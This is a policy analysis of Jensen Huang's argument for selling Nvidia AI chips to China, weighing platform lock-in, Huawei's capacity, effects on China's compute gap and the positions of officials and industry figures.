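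A global standard doesn't need to include everyone. The dollar, for example, makes up less than 60% of the world's foreign-exchange reserves. According to the think tank AEI, Huang wants the American stack to cover 90% of the world. At the end of 2025, chips designed by American companies already supplied 96% of the world's AI computing power. China has only about a tenth of that computing power, so the American share could stay near 90% even if China used only Chinese chips.

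### Would chip sales keep Chinese developers on Nvidia?

TechRadar's *China is going to win the AI race* quotes Huang as saying that a policy that loses "half of the world's AI developers" hurts America more in the long term. The exaggeration weakens his case, and he doesn't need it. A little over a third of top researchers work for Chinese organisations, which is enough to influence which chips get the best software.

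Huang's claim that developers use what they can get is better supported. Without a better choice, he told Patel, "you'll take the only choice you have". DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800s while it could buy them and put much more work into Huawei's chips once its supply of Nvidia chips became uncertain.

But Washington can't keep Chinese developers on Nvidia just by allowing sales, because Beijing can restrict purchases. H200s made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, EconoTimes reports, and Nvidia told shareholders that Chinese restrictions had stopped it from selling all the chips its licences covered. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who supports the platform argument, acknowledged in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors.

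Patel also objected that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without locking anyone in, and Chinese companies had still come to dominate electric cars and smartphones there. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said a driver can easily change brands, but replacing a computing platform takes a lot of time and money. His examples were x86, the processor design behind most PCs, and Arm, used in nearly all smartphones.

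Both designs have lasted for decades, but they are hardest to replace where millions of people depend on software that nobody will rewrite for them. A few giant companies, by contrast, buy most AI chips. Patel said that five cloud companies provided 60% of Nvidia's revenue and could write their own low-level code. He also noted that Google and Anthropic had trained Gemini and Claude, arguably two of the three best models at the time, on Google's own chips. The largest Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, can afford to adapt their software too.

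Huang answered that Nvidia's share was growing despite these alternatives. That suggests its customers stay mainly because its chips are better, and less because switching is hard. If so, Nvidia could win back many Chinese customers if Washington relaxed the rules in a few years, and staying out of China now would do less damage than he fears. He could object that Chinese developers will have built a complete set of software for Huawei's chips by then. But he told Patel that the restrictions had already forced Chinese developers to focus on domestic chips, although it was "not too late". If they have already done much of the software work, new sales can't prevent it.

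### Chinese models on American chips

Free Chinese models can create demand for American chips, as Huang says. Chinese open-weight models have become very popular abroad, and many of their users run them on Nvidia's hardware. By 2026 these models accounted for most of the traffic on OpenRouter. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 need a lot of computing power because they write out long chains of reasoning. In May 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that start-ups were tripling their output and the resulting revenue by running such models on Blackwell chips.

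This is much weaker evidence for selling chips to China. The models spread while the restrictions were in force, and their developers stayed on Nvidia's platform by using older stocks, renting chips abroad and, allegedly, buying smuggled ones. So far, the restrictions have not split the world into Chinese models that need Huawei and American models that need Nvidia, but they still might, especially now that Washington has limited the rentals.

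A model's parameters are numbers that any chip with enough memory and the right software can use. However, a developer can design a model to suit a particular chip, for example by choosing a number format that the chip handles quickly, sizing the model's experts to fit the chip's memory, or relying on fast connections between hundreds of neighbouring chips. The model would still run on other hardware, but more slowly or at a higher cost.

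Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if a DeepSeek model came out on Huawei first. Patel replied that American labs already move their models between chips, and that Anthropic uses Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's. Huang said this takes a lot of work. He was more worried about customers in the Middle East and the global south, who would choose whatever worked best "out of the box".

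Huang's worry is reasonable, since a telecoms company in Kenya may not have engineers who can rewrite a model's code. But it doesn't need them if somebody else adapts the model and shares the result. Nvidia and the cloud companies have a strong incentive to adapt any popular model, and they need to do it only once for everyone. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview could be a good test, because the company trained it entirely on Huawei's chips and published its parameters. If foreign operators can soon run it well on Nvidia's hardware, Huang's worry will look exaggerated.

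The popularity of Chinese models also shows that the companies in the "American stack" have different interests. Huang describes AI as a cake with five layers, from energy at the bottom, through chips and models, to applications at the top, and wants the United States to win all of them. But when a Kenyan company runs DeepSeek's model on Nvidia servers, Nvidia gains a customer and OpenAI misses out on one. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese open models, Huang argued that American companies should remain free to use them (Liang, 2026, *Jensen Huang, Silicon Valley pushback against ban on Chinese open source AI*). Allowing this would benefit Nvidia whether or not it benefited American model companies.

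### What would the United States gain from dominance?

The clearest gain is money from chip sales to China. Nvidia estimates that market at $50 billion, equivalent to about 12% of its data-centre revenue at the autumn 2026 rate. Much of the benefit would go to Nvidia's shareholders and Asian suppliers, but the United States would also collect taxes and could gain research and jobs. Nvidia is growing quickly without this income, so it doesn't need Chinese sales to stay ahead.

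The gains in influence and security are harder to measure, and Huang mostly relies on precedents. He told Patel that policies like the chip restrictions had driven American telecoms companies out of most of the world, leaving the United States without control of its own networks.

The United States lost its large network-equipment makers mainly through mergers and sales, so the history doesn't support Huang on the cause. The French company Alcatel merged with Lucent in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia's joint venture with Siemens in 2011. Neither Lucent nor Motorola left the business because Washington had forbidden it to sell to China. But Huawei did use its scale at home to win customers abroad, which supports Huang's warning about a protected market.

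His other examples, according to AEI, include solar power, rare earths and electric motors. Solar power, if anything, counts against his argument. Western companies sold Chinese manufacturers much of their early equipment, and those manufacturers still took over the industry, so open trade doesn't guarantee that China will remain a customer.

Huawei also has few chips to export and can't keep up with orders at home. In May 2026, Huang said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and selling its technology around the world, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. He had told Patel that Huawei shipped "millions" of chips in its record year, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 800,000. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, foreign customers would get about 87,000 H100 equivalents, compared with Nvidia's worldwide total of 23 million.

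Price could make Huawei a more serious competitor if it solves its production problems. At $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT and $70,000 for a B300, the prices that Epoch AI and Unemployment Labs use, $1 million buys 50 of the first or about 14 of the second:

- Memory bandwidth: 50 × 4.0 = 200 TB/s for Huawei, 14.3 × 8.0 ≈ 114 TB/s for Nvidia
- 8-bit arithmetic: about 30% less for Huawei than for Nvidia

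Huawei's Ascend chips could be good value for inference, even though each one is much weaker. But the prices may not cover the same equipment, and if servers and cables doubled the cost of the Ascends alone, their advantage in bandwidth per dollar would disappear. Their higher electricity bill would also matter in countries where power is expensive.

The protected home market may help Huawei improve its chips, because it gives the company money to spend on better designs and customers who find faults for it to fix. If Huawei sold all of the 1.5 million chips it expects to make in 2026 for $20,000 each, its revenue would be $30 billion, though many of them are probably cheaper. American sales in China would not take away much of this revenue now, because Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. They would hurt Huawei more once it had chips to spare, which may happen in a few years, so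 Huang's argument could become stronger then.

### What would Chinese labs gain from the chips?

If Nvidia sold $50 billion of H200s to China in a year at $30,000 each, it would sell about 1.7 million chips, each counting as one H100 equivalent. If Chinese companies have 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026, those sales would increase their computing power by about 40%.

The simple model that relates computing power to the gap between the two countries' AI gives a rough idea of the effect. With computing power growing 3.3-fold a year and training methods becoming three times as efficient:

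reduction in the gap = ln(5.7 ÷ 4) ÷ ln(3.3 × 3) ≈ 0.15 years, or just under two months

With sixfold gains in efficiency, the reduction would be about a month and a half. This assumes Huawei and other suppliers sell as much as before, which is realistic while chips are scarce. If the H200s replaced Huawei's chips one for one, the gap would not change.

Patel cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as an example of why two months could matter. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic held it back from the public so that companies could fix them first. Patel argued that if a Chinese lab had built a model like this earlier, American companies would have had less time to prepare. He added that a model that can break into computers is more dangerous if its owner has enough chips to run a million copies instead of a thousand.

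Huang replied that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing power, of a kind that was abundant in China. Anthropic's chief science officer has since said that most of the company's 2026 models took less computation to train than outsiders thought, which gives Huang's claim some support. But a lab also needs chips to run the experiments that make such a model possible and to serve the model to many users. Patel argued that every additional chip helps, so a sale matters however many chips China already has.

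He also pointed out a tension in Huang's case. Huang says China has enough chips without Nvidia's, but also that Chinese companies want Nvidia's because they are better. If better chips let a lab train better models, selling them to the lab gives it an advantage. Huang answered that Nvidia's chips were better mainly because they were easier to program. When pressed, he agreed that sales would give China more computing power but said the United States would benefit anyway from having developers on its platform.

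The drawbacks of selling chips to China come sooner than the benefits. Chinese developers can use an H200 soon after delivery, but the platform gains depend on them still using Nvidia years later, on Beijing letting them, and on foreign customers caring which chips a model was designed for. Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about how quickly AI will matter. People who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive will give these later gains little weight. Huang told investors in 2025 that AI was becoming infrastructure, like electricity and the internet, and someone who expects it to spread slowly through every industry has more reason to think about market share in 2035.

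Tom's Hardware reports that Huang said China's armed forces would avoid American technology and didn't need it. They would have good reason to distrust it, but C4ADS found that some Chinese buyers of restricted chips had ties to the defence industry. According to CBS News, Huang once said he was certain that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, but he gave no such assurance when House lawmakers questioned him in December 2026. If the Chinese military does avoid Nvidia's chips, American control of the platform will give Washington little power over that military.

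### Who supports and opposes sales to China

Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, and so do the companies that build servers around its chips. Huang says he wants limits on what Nvidia can sell there, but every version of his argument supports allowing more sales than the strictest controls would.

Sacks, a technology investor, has been the argument's best-known supporter around Trump. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, he defended them, arguing that a less capable Nvidia chip could stop Huawei from taking the entire Chinese market. He also treats the American share of the world market as a measure of who is winning the AI race. But the administration is not united. ABC News reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead.

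Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is the industry's most prominent opponent of chip sales to China. "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China," he wrote in a July 2026 policy statement quoted by EconoTimes. Patel recalled Amodei comparing such sales to Boeing boasting that it had made the casings for North Korea's nuclear missiles. Huang called the comparison "lunacy" and said later in the interview that Patel's reasoning would apply equally to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity.

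Amodei also has a commercial interest. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese labs, and might find chips cheaper or easier to get if those labs could buy fewer. Huang complained to Patel that the restrictions sacrificed the chip industry's second-largest market "for the benefit of one company". Nvidia has at least as much money at stake. Both men's interests are good reasons to check their claims against independent evidence, though they don't show that either man is wrong.

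In Congress, opposition to chip sales comes from both parties. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the December hearing that Huang had spent years "boosting the profits of his company" at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's transcript. She also said she had never met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, rejected the measure of success that Huang and Sacks prefer, saying that the AI race was "not simply about market share". He said the door to China "must be slammed shut".

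Some lawmakers also want to know whether Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, influenced Jensen Huang's lobbying. Senator Ruben Gallego told him that spies try to influence people as well as gather information, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (Decoding Fox News, 2026). John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, had raised a similar question in November. The question is fair to investigate, but Nvidia had a financial motive worth billions of dollars to seek Chinese sales without anyone's influence, and the merits of the argument for those sales don't depend on who encouraged it.

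Researchers who study security and export controls have less direct financial interest in the outcome, though some of their institutions openly favour tight controls. The Institute for Progress and the Council on Foreign Relations have both focused on how much computing power a sale would give China.

The Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would like as many Nvidia chips as they can get, at least for training. Beijing has let them have some but wants them to support domestic suppliers. Huawei benefits from both US and Chinese restrictions, since each one removes a competitor from its home market.

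### Exporting to the rest of the world

A person can accept most of Huang's argument and still oppose sales to China. If Nvidia sells chips to a Brazilian hospital group, the hospitals join the American platform and no Chinese lab gains computing power, provided the chips stay there. Buyers in countries like Brazil may also be able to choose between American and Chinese suppliers one day, so winning them early could be valuable.

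Huang makes both cases. According to Droulers, he said in May 2025, when Trump was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, that "limiting American technology around the world is precisely wrong." That rule mostly affected third countries, so one could agree with Huang about it without wanting to relax the controls on China.

The third-country market is also large. In the same month, Nvidia welcomed plans for a 500-megawatt project in Saudi Arabia and a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates. At about 2 kilowatts for each GB300, including servers and cooling, the Emirati campus alone could hold 2.5 million chips. These would be equivalent to more than 6 million H100s, well above the total for all Chinese companies at the end of 2026. At $70,000 each, they would cost $175 billion, three and a half times Nvidia's estimate of the annual Chinese market. The campus may never reach that size, but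 the plans suggest that Nvidia can build a very large foreign installed base without China.

On 23 July 2025, Trump turned the idea into a government programme with an executive order called *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. It told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care and farming. Each group must name the countries it wants to sell to, and the government can support the chosen packages with loans and guarantees. The companies must still comply with export controls, so the programme is mainly a way to compete with China in other countries.

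The administration has treated China separately. It allowed sales of the H20 again that July and licensed the H200 in 2026, but TechRadar reports that Trump wanted to reserve the most advanced Blackwell chips for American users. H200 sales are capped at half of what the exporter sells in the United States, which fits Huang's principle that America should always have more chips than anyone else. But America's lead could still shrink, because the cap would let China's purchases grow along with America's.

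The November 2026 rule on remote access made the two aims harder to reconcile. In announcing it, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the United States remained committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". That claim is believable for American cloud companies, which don't need the country-based licence for places such as Thailand and Brazil. But the rule puts local companies that want to own American chips at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to consider Huawei, if Huawei ever has enough chips to sell.

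The rule also ended a partial compromise between the two sides. When Chinese labs rented large Nvidia clusters in Malaysia, their engineers kept writing code for CUDA, American companies earned money from the chips, and the hardware stayed where Washington could pressure its owner. Under the platform argument, losing those customers is a drawback of the rule, but the Bureau judged that the labs' access to the computing power was the greater danger.
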